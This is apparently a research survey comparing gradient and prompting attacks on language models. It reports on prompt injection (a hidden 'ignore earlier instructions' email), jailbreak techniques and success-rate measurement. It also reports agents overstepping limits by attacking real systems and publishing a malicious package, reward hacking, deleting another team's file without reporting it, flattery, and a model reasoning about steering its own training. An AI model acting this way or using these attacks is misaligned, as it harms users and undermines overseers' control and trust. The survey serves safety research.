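Prompt injection differs from the other attacks because the user may be its victim. Riley Goodside publicised an early form in September 2022, using typed inputs that made GPT-3 ignore its instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison named the attack. In the form that worries companies most, the attacker never talks to the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and show a malicious link, which the user then clicks.

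Prompt injection works because models often have trouble telling instructions from material they are only supposed to read. The harm depends on the product. If an assistant can only write summaries, the attacker needs the user to click a link. If it can also search private files and send emails, it might leak the files without the user doing anything. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend cleaning up the model's input and training the model to prioritize some instructions over others, but warn that neither removes the risk. They used prompt injection to extract private data in several of their tests but don't report how often it worked. A single success rate would mean little anyway, because the danger from the same model varies by product.

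Bullwinkel and colleagues belong to Microsoft's red team, which by October 2024 had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. One of the eight lessons they report is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system." They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better.

In one case, Microsoft's testers tried a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when the instructions were laid over an image as text. This looks like mismatched generalisation, since the model could read words in a picture but hadn't learned to refuse harmful requests there. Carlini and colleagues had already used gradients to alter pixels and found that images were a weak point, but Microsoft's testers only had to add text to an image.

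The team's most effective attacks often combined faults in several parts of a system. In one operation, they used prompts in a low-resource language to find a product's internal functions. They then used a prompt injection to make the product write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. In another operation, the product used an outdated video-processing program, and a specially made video file could give an attacker access to internal resources. Neither gradients nor prompts would have revealed that fault, because it was not in the model.

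Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than optimised suffixes, despite the attention researchers have given to GCG. They give no counts, but Shen and colleagues' collection shows that people shared many handwritten prompts. This popularity doesn't show that handwritten prompts work better, because people can also read a role-play prompt, adapt it and enjoy showing it to others, which is hard to do with a string of gibberish.

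The report describes one company's experience. It doesn't include how often the team tried gradient attacks, or a comparison of those attacks with prompting on the same product with the same time and budget. Russinovich invented Crescendo and helped write the report, so its praise of the attack as highly effective comes partly from the inventor. The report is good evidence that a skilled team can break many commercial products without gradients. It is much weaker evidence of what the same team would have found with them, which requires direct comparisons of the methods.

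### Prompting has streetlights too

Researchers who rely on prompting can try many kinds of attack and still test for only a few kinds of harm. Yong et al., Zeng et al., and Russinovich et al. all tested their attacks on requests from AdvBench, a list the GCG team had compiled.

Company policies also shape what testers look for. Shen and colleagues took their 13 categories of forbidden question from OpenAI's usage policy, and a test built this way leaves out any harm the policy doesn't mention. Jailbreaks succeeded most often on questions about political lobbying, at 86% across six models, followed by legal opinions at 79%. A chatbot that gives a legal opinion may break its developer's rules, but many people wouldn't consider this as serious as helping to build a weapon.

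Most testing is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets contained only English, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found the gap between languages was growing. Even multilingual datasets can have large gaps. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined two groups of African languages and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either. Safety training sometimes carries over to other languages. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the models also resisted attacks surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Those languages are all widely used, so the result is weak evidence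 about how the models would behave in a language like Zulu.

Research that uses only prompts can also rely on open-weight models. Six of the seven models in Pan and colleagues' study had open weights. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tried five families of handwritten attack on seven models, all with open weights and 3 to 14 billion parameters. Disguising the text worked best, producing harmful or partly harmful replies 62.3% of the time, but only 7.1% of the replies were fully harmful. A language model judged the replies, and nobody had yet properly checked its judgements against human ones.

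Human testers also tend to look for weaknesses that are easy to find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises in which people or language models attacked AI systems to find their faults. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of risk because they could easily get harmful output, and harder risks may have gone untested. Experts with more time chose different risks and explored them in more depth. All of these testers are also limited by their imagination, as gradient researchers are when they choose a loss.

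The instructions that testers receive can steer them too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words, and that some never explained what counted as harmful. They then took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. They used a language model to rewrite each set nine times, once for each combination of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and three levels of detail, giving 45 versions.

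The same language model then served as the tester. It wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them against each of five open-weight models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Only the instructions and the target varied.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Named a broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Named a narrower kind | 16.1% |
| Named one specific harm | 17.3% |
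| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Included examples | 21.7% |
| Had no examples | 14.4% |
| Defined harm | 15.1% |
| Didn't define harm | 18.7% |

Naming one specific harm instead of a broad category raised the success rate for psychological harm from 20.7% to 22.7%, but lowered it for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5%. The physical harm rate fell much further on GLM-5.2, the largest target, from 13.9% to 5.3%, because the model refused requests about the most dangerous subjects.

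The kind of harm named in the instructions affected success nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, those changes would raise it to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively. Both effects are modest, and the instruction properties in the table explained only about 6% of the variation in results.

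The comparisons involving examples and definitions are also weaker than those involving the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the team assigned. Examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets could explain their apparent effects. The testers were language models, and people might respond differently to the same wording. The main targets all had open weights because the team asked several companies for permission to test their closed models and got no reply, but the same patterns appeared when the team repeated the work with one proprietary model.

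Feffer and colleagues conclude that whoever writes the instructions for an exercise largely chooses the range of risks it covers. This is reasonable, since testers who look only for physical harm won't learn much about psychological harm. But the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many different weaknesses they exposed. Instructions that produce more successful attacks could still lead testers to the same weakness repeatedly.

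## Which failures appear when nobody is attacking the model?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people. It praised absurd business ideas, and in one widely shared conversation it supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. These replies came from ordinary conversations rather than attacks, and some users posted them.

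OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that a ChatGPT update had done well in automated tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could then notice the problem. OpenAI doesn't mention using a gradient search to find it, and outsiders couldn't have run one on a closed model.

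An easily computed score may have helped cause the failure. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give flattery a thumbs-up. The trial also measured whether users liked the replies, so it was unlikely to expose the problem.

### Agents on the real internet

An AI agent can work for hours with nobody watching, so researchers find out what it did from the transcript, a record of its actions and the reasoning it wrote between them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and analysed the first three in depth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

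The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment at Irregular, an outside testing company, left them connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. The model spent most of the run trying to open an account there, then published a malicious package with the same name, which 15 outside systems installed. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a real security company's database.

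In its written reasoning, the model generally called all this a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan, and let it continue from there many times. Stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that it was real from about 11% to 88%. With this evidence, the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of continuations, roughly as often as without it. It gave up the original upload only when a message was explicit that the target was on the public internet.

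Anthropic found the incidents by searching its records. Hardly anyone outside the company could have read these transcripts, and its audits before release had given no warning. To explain the incidents, Anthropic read the model's reasoning, asked it follow-up questions, reran edited transcripts and examined activations. None of these methods uses gradients to search for inputs, though examining activations did require white-box access. The activations weakly suggested that the model was less sure it was in a simulation than its text implied, but Anthropic trusted the written reasoning and the follow-up answers more.

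In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Usually the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The sites' owners could perhaps have seen the activity in their logs, but they would have struggled to tell that it came from a model under test.

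### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Outsiders can study some kinds of misconduct with only a paid account. One is reward hacking, in which an agent passes a task's checks without doing what the user wanted. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the rate of reward hacking for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

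InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. All five are closed models. Several open-weight models also had high rates, but a researcher who tested only open-weight models would have missed the two highest.

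Gray Swan measured this without gradients, by giving agents tasks and checking what they did. The UK government's AI Security Institute came across the same behaviour while testing what models can do. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of those tests.

### Open weights without gradients

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Two researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, were reading transcripts from standard tests of the model when they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later training (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). For example, it considered that a bad action now might be rewarded, which would make similar actions more likely in future.

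The researchers hadn't tried to provoke this, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and act on them later. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe it was protecting the goals its developer wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit developed from elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results.

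The discovery required no gradients. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 could have run it and read what it wrote. Open weights probably helped, since companies that sell closed models often show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. Two weeks later, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Irregular had found the same model cheating and violating instructions, again by watching what it did.

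However, open weights give researchers only the finished model. Højmark and Newman argue that this kind of reasoning is most worrying during training, so someone needs to look for it in the training transcripts, which the developer holds.

### Writing conduct as a loss

A researcher could easily find a loss for each of these failures, but it would measure a proxy rather than the failure itself.

| Failure | Easy to measure | What matters |
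|---|---|---|
| Flattery | How likely the model is to praise an idea | Whether the idea deserves praise |
| Acting on real systems | Whether the agent uploaded a package | Whether the site was real, and whether the agent had good reason to know |
| Cheating | Whether the work passed the checks | Whether the agent did the job |
| Reasoning about training | Whether the reasoning mentions training | Whether the thought changed what the model did |

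Whether an entry in the right-hand column counts as a failure depends on context. "This is a great plan" can be flattery or sound advice, depending on the conversation. The commands that Claude Mythos 5 used to publish its package might have been a legitimate solution in a properly isolated exercise.

Programs that look for cheating can also flag legitimate solutions. According to *GLM-5.3*, the model's download page, its developer removed one automatic check because it produced false alarms. The check was meant to catch solutions that called an outside AI service, but it also flagged programs that used OpenAI's software library to reach a model running locally. The developer had an AI model inspect the solutions instead. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that AI judges and human inspectors can both be unreliable.

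Length is another obstacle, as it is with long conversations. The runs in the four Claude incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and trying all of GCG's 256,000 candidates one after another on a ten-hour run would take about 290 years. A fixed target phrase wouldn't help, because a model can act recklessly through many different sequences of commands.

Once people have recognised a failure, they can often build a score for it. Efroni plants detectable shortcuts in programming tasks so a program can count how often agents take them. Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents as a test that measures how often each model acts harmfully. A researcher could in principle use such a score in the method that Geisler and colleagues used to judge whole replies, and search for prompts that make the behaviour more likely. Nobody seems to have aimed a gradient search at these four failures before they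 came to light, so the cases can't show that such a search would have missed them.

### Rare situations and suspected tests

Watching a model is a poor way to find rare behavior. The first three Claude incidents spanned six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

But the behaviour was rare mainly because the situation was rare. In Anthropic's recreation of the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A tester who had thought of that set-up could have found the problem in a few runs, but would also have needed a model without the usual safeguards. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits, and more access would not have given testers the idea.

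Ordinary tests can miss cheating for a similar reason. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, perhaps because honest solutions were harder to find. Reading the agents' reasoning helps but doesn't always reveal the cheating, since only 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification.

Searching more transcripts means leaving most of the reading to software. Anthropic's first search missed a set of relevant runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation misled them too.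 NIST, the US standards agency, used software to look for cheating in old test transcripts and had people confirm every case it reported, but it warns that the software may have missed others.

Models may also act differently when they suspect a test. Mythos 5 used its supposed belief that it was in a simulation to justify attacking real systems, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is checking. Its account of that belief also changed with the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary follow-up question and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note.

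The problem affects the recreated tests too. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet. OpenAI found that some of its models' reasoning about tests and rewards was so tangled that researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model thought it was in a test.

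### The developers' streetlight

Developers can search hundreds of millions of transcripts from their models that nobody else may read, and they decide how much to publish. This is a second source of bias in which failures are found and published, and it is unrelated to gradient access. InternetUA notes that most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests.

Control over transcripts affects whether people hear of a failure and how they understand it. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness. Outsiders had little evidence to check the first explanation against until Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript with the second one.

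Anthropic has also given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic discovered the runs its first search had missed. Outside testers can sometimes produce transcripts of their own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute found in its tests of Mythos 5, but ordinary customers can't get the version it tested, which lacked the normal cybersecurity safeguards.

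A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. Much of the detail in this part of the literature comes from Anthropic, but that doesn't mean its models misbehave more than others. In Gray Swan's test, which evaluates every developer's models the same way, Claude Fable 5.2 had one of the lower rates of cheating.

Users also report failures, though their reports have different gaps. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents, taken from a site where programmers report software faults and from two discussion forums. About 43% concern agents that did more than the user wanted, and 9% concern flattery. These shares are a poor guide to how common each failure is, because users will probably complain about lost files but may not see flattery as a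 problem to report.

METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. No agent in the listed incidents managed to disable its monitors or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is encouraging, but the list was drawn up largely from surviving records, so it would probably look much the same if a few agents had succeeded.

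## When both methods attack the same safeguard, which does better?

Neither gradient attacks nor prompting attacks win every comparison. On ordinary open-weight models, gradient search does as well as or sometimes better than an automated prompting attack given the same number of tries. On models trained to resist attacks, older versions of both do badly, while human attackers and newer automated attacks that write whole messages do much better. Most of these studies give every method the same list of harmful requests, so they measure how often each method gets past a safeguard but provide much less evidence on whether the methods find different failures.

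### Comparisons from 2024

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, compared experienced human testers with six automated attacks on defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The testers could talk to the model but couldn't see its weights or output probabilities. Up to three of them tried each of 240 harmful requests, for at most 30 minutes each. The automated attacks had one message per attempt. Only GCG and AutoPrompt used gradients. The other four included PAIR, in which a language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt.

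The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against circuit breakers and two other defences. Latent adversarial training trains the model to refuse even while its activations are being disturbed. DeRTa trains the model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse.

| Attack | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training | DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in conversation | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
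| At least one of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| GCG (gradients) | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| PAIR (prompting) | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |

GCG and PAIR are within six points of each other on every defence. The large gap is between single-message automated attacks and people who hold a conversation, and more than 90% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. So the study is good evidence that single-message tests missed a lot, but little evidence about whether gradients work better than prompting.

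People also did better on a model that had supposedly unlearned dangerous biology. They recovered answers to 11 more of the 43 test questions than all six automated attacks combined, although it took them 240 hours.

Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as a direct comparison between human and automated attacks. The human testers could send several messages per conversation, while GCG used the model's weights. Human testing also costs far more than the automated attacks, which ran with default settings.

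*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes an attack that optimizes a suffix, as GCG does, but without gradients. It changes a few tokens of the suffix at random and keeps the change if "Sure" becomes more likely as the first word of the model's reply. This requires output probabilities, which is grey-box access. On Llama 2 7B, the full attack succeeded on all 50 test requests. In earlier tests by other researchers, GCG had succeeded on 54% and PAIR on 10%.

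In that attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues combined random changes with a long template of rules about how the model should begin and which words it must avoid. The template alone never worked on Llama 2 7B. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. The GCG figure comes from an attack without the template or these starting suffixes. The result shows that this kind of attack can work without gradients, but not that random changes are better than gradient-guided ones. When Geisler and colleagues varied only how the changes were chosen, the gradient-guided changes did better.

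Whether GCG or PAIR does better also depends on the target model. GCG did better on Llama 2, but on R2D2, a model trained against GCG, it succeeded 6% of the time and PAIR 48%. The Llama 2 and R2D2 figures come from different sets of requests, so only the ranking within each model is informative. A handwritten prompt that included an example of a harmful answer worked on R2D2 90% of the time without any search.

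### Twelve defences, four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues made the broadest attempt to break defences by several methods. In October 2025 they reported attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers. They used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient search, in the form of ordinary GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes prompts, receives a score for each, and is then trained to write more like the high-scoring ones.
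- Search, in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts so far, for up to 800 tries.
- An online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, but the success rate also depended on the model being protected. Spotlighting marks parts of the input so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted. Search attacks got past it 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% of the time on GPT-5 Mini.

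The study doesn't rank the four methods, because the team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work against each defence. It used search and human attackers on eight defences, reinforcement learning on four, and gradients on only one.

Both methods were tested against RPO, a safeguard that adds protective text to the prompt. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, nearly a tie. The team considers gradient attacks unreliable in general, but this comparison doesn't support that view.

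The reinforcement-learning attack on RPO wasn't a pure prompting attack either, because its score combined a harmfulness rating with the probability that the target model gave to a chosen harmful reply. An outsider who could see only the model's text couldn't have run it in that form. Both attacks on RPO partly optimized the probability of a harmful reply, and they differed mainly in how they searched.

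A more direct comparison between people and the search attack used 29 prompt-injection scenarios with AI agents. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. But the search ran only once per scenario, whereas in many scenarios dozens or hundreds of people tried. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%.

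Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search attack did, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search attack. A crowd of people is clearly a strong attacker, but there is little evidence that a skilled individual beats a good automated search.

One advantage of attacks that work in ordinary language is that they can use a description of the defence, as one of the defences, MELON, shows. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON treats the action as the result of an injection. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without a description of MELON. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a full description, it wrote injections that told the agent not to take the malicious action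 if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. GCG can't read a description, so a person would first have to turn it into a new loss.

### An equal number of tries

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by allowing each attack the same number of replies from the target model, 512 per request. It also introduces its own attack, IHO, which trains a language model to write prompts that draw harmful replies from the target, as scored by a judge model. IHO computes gradients for the attacking model's weights but needs only text from the target.

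The table gives success rates on 40 requests that were not used to train IHO. The last three rows are for versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80% | 65% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82% | 85% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 12% | 72% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 12% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0% | 17% | 53% |

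GCG did better than PAIR on two of the three undefended models and slightly worse on the third. On another 60 requests, the two attacks were tied or nearly tied on both Qwen models, and GCG was again well ahead on Llama. If prompting were generally the better way to search, PAIR should have beaten GCG on these undefended models.

GCG and PAIR both rarely succeed against the defended models, so a tester who had only those two would have thought the defences fairly good. But IHO's success doesn't show that gradients were the problem. IHO is scored on whole replies, while GCG is scored on the opening phrase, and Geisler and colleagues had already found that scoring whole replies greatly improves a gradient attack. IHO was also trained on the other 60 requests before its 512 tries on these.

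Prompting has a clearer advantage when a product combines several models. Limbach and colleagues added a detector that reads each prompt and reply, and substitutes a refusal if the reply is harmful. They list GCG as inapplicable to this setup. Against Qwen 7B with the detector, PAIR succeeded on 23% of the requests and IHO on 65%.

The team also wanted to test OpenAI's models, but it lost its account during preliminary experiments, despite having a research grant for such testing. It did not test Anthropic's models for similar reasons, and instead attacked GLM-5.3-Flash through the developer's interface. The choice of models can therefore be skewed even in research that doesn't need model weights.

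### Weak in kind, or under-developed?

Many of the results in which gradient attacks do poorly come from GCG, a 2023 attack often run with its default settings. *Claudini* is the best evidence that these results understate how well gradient attacks can work. It gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of more than 30 existing attacks and asked them for better ones. In each round, an agent proposed a method, implemented it, tested it with a fixed amount of computing and used the result to plan the next attempt.

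The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that labels messages safe or unsafe so that other products can use it as a filter. The attack adds 30 tokens to a harmful message to make the filter skip its reasoning and answer "safe". The best existing method succeeded on 19 of 40 new requests, or 48%. The agents' best method succeeded on 32, or 80%, and a method from a separate run that started from scratch reached 75%.

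The second was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3 that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Here the success rate rose from 82% to 100%. The agents had never worked on this model. They had developed the methods on three smaller, unrelated models by trying to make them output random strings of tokens.

Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings. The agents had few new ideas, and Claude did far worse when it started with only GCG rather than all the published attacks in the collection. Even a standard tuning program, with no AI agent, cut the loss of one leading attack by more than half. If researchers could have made such gains from existing parts, gradient methods were under-developed, at least as ways of minimising a loss. The GCG scores in older comparisons are probably well below what a carefully tuned gradient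 attack would have achieved.

This still isn't evidence that gradients beat prompting. *Claudini* compared the new methods only with other programs that optimise a suffix, not with people or language models that write attacks. The same treatment could improve prompting attacks. The search method in Nasr and colleagues' study already resembles it, since a language model proposes changes and a score is used to choose which to keep.

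Both targets also suited gradient search unusually well because the attack only had to produce a short output. A filter outputs only a label, so it has failed once the suffix makes it output "safe". The attack on Meta-SecAlign likewise aimed to make the model print the single word "Hacked". In a jailbreak, GCG can make the model begin its reply as intended, but the rest of the answer may be useless. Gradient attacks may therefore be very good for testing classifiers and other components with short outputs, but less good for testing chatbots that write long replies.

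Better optimisation doesn't remove the objective's limits, because all the agents' methods still look for a short string that produces a chosen output in one reply. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to lower its training loss in ways that didn't help on new requests, such as making the suffix longer than the rules allowed and reusing the last successful one. Agents like this can make any search with a computable score much more productive, which could widen the gap between failures that are easy to score and those that aren't.

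### Why 96% and 100% can't be compared

Two of these studies attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B. *Claudini* used gradients and reports 100%, while Nasr and colleagues worked without them and report 96%. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that gradients work better.

| | Nasr and colleagues | *Claudini* |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A language model rewrites the injected text | Gradient search for a 20-token suffix |
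| Access to the target | Queries and replies | Weights |
| The model's job | To act as an agent with workplace and travel tools | To follow a written instruction |
| What counts as success | The agent carries out the attacker's task | The model prints "Hacked" |
| Test cases | 80 | 50 |
| Limit on effort | 800 queries | A fixed amount of computing |

Two testers might examine an assistant that orders groceries and reads product reviews. One checks whether a hidden sentence in a review can make it order a hundred bananas. The other checks whether some hidden text can make it write the word "banana". An assistant that asks its owner to confirm every order might pass the first test and fail the second. Another might never write the stray word but still order bananas when a review says customers must do so before they can check out.

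It isn't obvious which test is harder. Printing one word is much simpler than carrying out an unauthorised action, which requires an agent to choose the right tools and give them the right details. But an attacker can make an action seem like a sensible part of the user's task, while "Hacked" is an odd reply to almost any instruction. Meta-SecAlign was also trained on injections that involved no tools, which are closer to the word test, so it may have been better prepared for that test.

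The samples are also small. A 96% success rate on 80 cases is 77 successes, and 50 successes out of 50 are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 94%. Even if both teams had used the same test, a four-point difference would be very weak evidence that one method is better.

Each study supports a narrower conclusion. An attacker without the weights can usually make this model misuse its tools, and an attacker with the weights can reliably make it print a chosen word. Finding out which method is better would require running both on the same tasks, with the same definition of success and comparable budgets.

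### What a success rate counts

The problem with Meta-SecAlign is common. Luo and Han (2026) point out in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that even "attack success rate" has several definitions. Some studies report the share of attempts that succeed. Others report the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, or at least one of several versions of the attack does. If a tester makes five attempts at each of ten requests and exactly one attempt works on each, the success rate is 20% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

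More tries can raise the success rate even without an attack. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests to six models. On average, 23% of the requests drew a harmful reply at least once in 5 tries, and 37% did in 80. In their main tests of 19 attacks, they allowed 15 tries per request for prompts built with white-box methods and 80 for attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. Because the number of tries is equal only within each group, their results can be used to rank attacks within a group but not to compare the groups.

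The choice of judge can change the result even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, with 50 requests each. They scored the replies in three ways: with the GCG team's check for refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on human preferences, and with a language model that followed written criteria, including how specific and convincing the answer was.

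An attack that translates requests into less-used languages had a success rate of 96.0% by the first method and 2.7% by the third. For one model, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English.

The same data include GCG and two prompting attacks, PAIR and the persuasion techniques of Zeng and colleagues. These are the attacks' success rates across all three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Written criteria |
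|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 66% | 21% | 27% |
| PAIR | 91% | 46% | 21% |
| Persuasion | 62% | 7% | 53% |

GCG comes second in every column, behind PAIR on the first two measures and persuasion on the third. A researcher could honestly report that the gradient attack does better than persuasion, or much worse, depending on the judge.

The third column is probably closest to what people mean by a successful attack, since it is the only one that measures whether the reply is specific and convincing. But Nguyen and colleagues hadn't systematically checked the judge used for it against human labels, and the attacks had unequal budgets. GCG ran for 250 steps, half the number in its original version.

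Changing how many tries each attack gets can also reverse a ranking when the judge stays the same. On one model, repeatedly rewriting the request beat a science-fiction scenario by 64% to 32%. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed both attacks at most five replies per request, which gave the scenario more tries than before and the rewriting fewer. Under that limit, the scenario won by 66% to 16%.

Human checks lower the measured success rates further. Limbach and colleagues had a person label replies that their automated judge had called harmful, and found that it could overstate success by as much as 213%. At that rate, a true success rate of 20% would appear as 63%. IHO still beat its strongest rival after the correction. The check didn't include GCG or PAIR, so nobody knows whether the correction would have changed their order.

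### The same weaknesses or different ones?

Success rates alone may not show whether two attacks break the same requests. Li and colleagues' results for DeRTa give a rough idea of the overlap. None of the six automated attacks succeeded on more than 35% of the requests, but 68% of the requests were broken by at least one of them. If the attacks had all broken the same requests, the combined figure would have stayed at 35%. If their successes had been independent, it would have been about 86%. So the attacks overlapped, but each added something. Some of that gain may be luck, since running one attack six times would also have broken more requests than running it once.

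A defence that ranks well against one method and badly against another is a more useful sign that the methods exploit different weaknesses. Cygnet, a closed model with a form of circuit breakers, resisted every ordinary automated attack in its developers' tests. In Li and colleagues' tests, automated attacks succeeded on 8.3% of requests to the open circuit-breaker model. But people broke Cygnet more often, on 70.4% of requests compared with 51.7% for the open model. The automated results come from different teams, so they only suggest that a low success rate for automated attacks is a poor guide to how a model will fare against people. Li and colleagues also found that some kinds of harm, such as harassment and bullying, were harder for automated attacks to elicit than for people.

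The testers' comments are more specific than the scores and point to gaps that a developer could investigate. Against circuit breakers, testers often succeeded by inventing new names for forbidden things, because certain words seemed to trigger the defence. Against DeRTa, one tester relied on asking the model to say the opposite of what it meant, which hardly worked on the model with latent adversarial training.

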